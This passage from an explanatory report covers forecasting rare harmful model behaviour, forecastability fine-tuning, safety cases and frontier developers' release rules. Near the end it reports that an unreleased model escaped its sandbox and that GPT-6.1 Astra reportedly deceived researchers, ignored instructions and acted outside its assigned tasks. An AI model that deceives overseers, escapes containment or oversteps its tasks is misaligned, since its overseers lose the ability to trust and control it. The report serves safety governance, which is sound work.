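The choice between the mask and direct risk minimization is less clear. The mask usually gave better forecasts for a similar reduction in risk, but direct risk minimization is simpler and developers have more experience with it. A developer who has the resources to try both should compare them on the same capability tests.

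The method takes little computation at the scale of these experiments. Each training run on the smallest language model in the main password experiment took roughly 8 to 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Collecting and scoring the prompts may take more resources, because every training set must include a deployment set much larger than the fit set. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small fit sets, such as when new kinds of task arrive during deployment.

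A developer making a single release decision has less to gain from this fine-tuning. If they have already scored a million representative prompts, they can look up the worst of them and need a forecast only for the risks of handling more prompts than that. Fine-tuning could make that forecast more accurate, but the experiments tested only 20-fold extrapolation, far less than a release thousands of times larger than the test would require.

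Forecastability training can also make a forecast worse. In one run on natural prompts, listing the forbidden words in the system prompt lowered the squared forecast error from 1.01 to 0.80, and the training then raised it to 1.77. This was a single run with a small model, but a developer in that position should keep the new system prompt and discard the fine-tuned model.

### What rules and safety cases require

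The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Developers who follow its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, define what level of risk is acceptable and include a safety margin when they decide whether a model meets it. The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the safeguards and the assessments, for example by considering how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A record of earlier forecasts and their errors would be useful evidence of that accuracy, but the Code doesn't set a numerical margin or require tail forecasts.

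A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. A tail forecast of harmful behaviour fits best with the argument from trustworthiness, because it estimates what the model would do rather than what it is able to do.

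The forecast would be only one step in a safety case. The developer would also have to show that the fit set is representative, that the score measures the relevant harm, and that the margin covers the forecast's errors. Forecastability training can make the margin easier to defend, but after that training the developer would need separate evidence, such as an audit of whole replies, that the score still measures the harm.

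Some failures are also too serious for this kind of limit. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explicitly limits its argument to settings that can tolerate some errors. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on the worst prompt might be reasonable for offensive language, but it would be hard to defend for a failure that could kill many people, particularly if users can send the same prompt thousands of times.

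OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes beyond release decisions and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

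OpenAI's release rules depend more on judgment than on a numerical limit. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For the more severe "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how these practices fit the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, as OpenAI acknowledges, so a forecast that satisfies one might not satisfy the other.

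### What release standards cost in time

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show that safety standards can delay a developer's work considerably. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also cites early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

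In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers probably waited about a month longer for an upgrade. That same month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

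A better tail forecast would not have prevented GPT-6.1 Astra's delay, because the model's problems were common enough to appear in ordinary tests. Forecasts matter when a model passes its tests but might fail on rarer inputs. In that case, an unnecessarily wide safety margin could cause a similar delay for a safe model.

Developers also have a reason to choose a narrow margin, because a wide one can delay release. A developer could train a model, see a forecast just over the limit, and then decide that a smaller margin was justified. To prevent this, the developer could fix the limit and the rule for calculating the margin before training, and have someone outside the product team apply them. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took a similar precaution when they registered a prediction about misbehaviour before a release.

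Their work is also the closest known practice to tail forecasting at a large developer, but it estimates how often a model will misbehave, not how bad its worst prompt will be. Researchers at Anthropic helped develop tail forecasting, though it is unclear whether any developer uses it to decide on releases. No developer is known to have used forecastability training on a released model. Schwarzer and Niekum leave tests on frontier models to future work.
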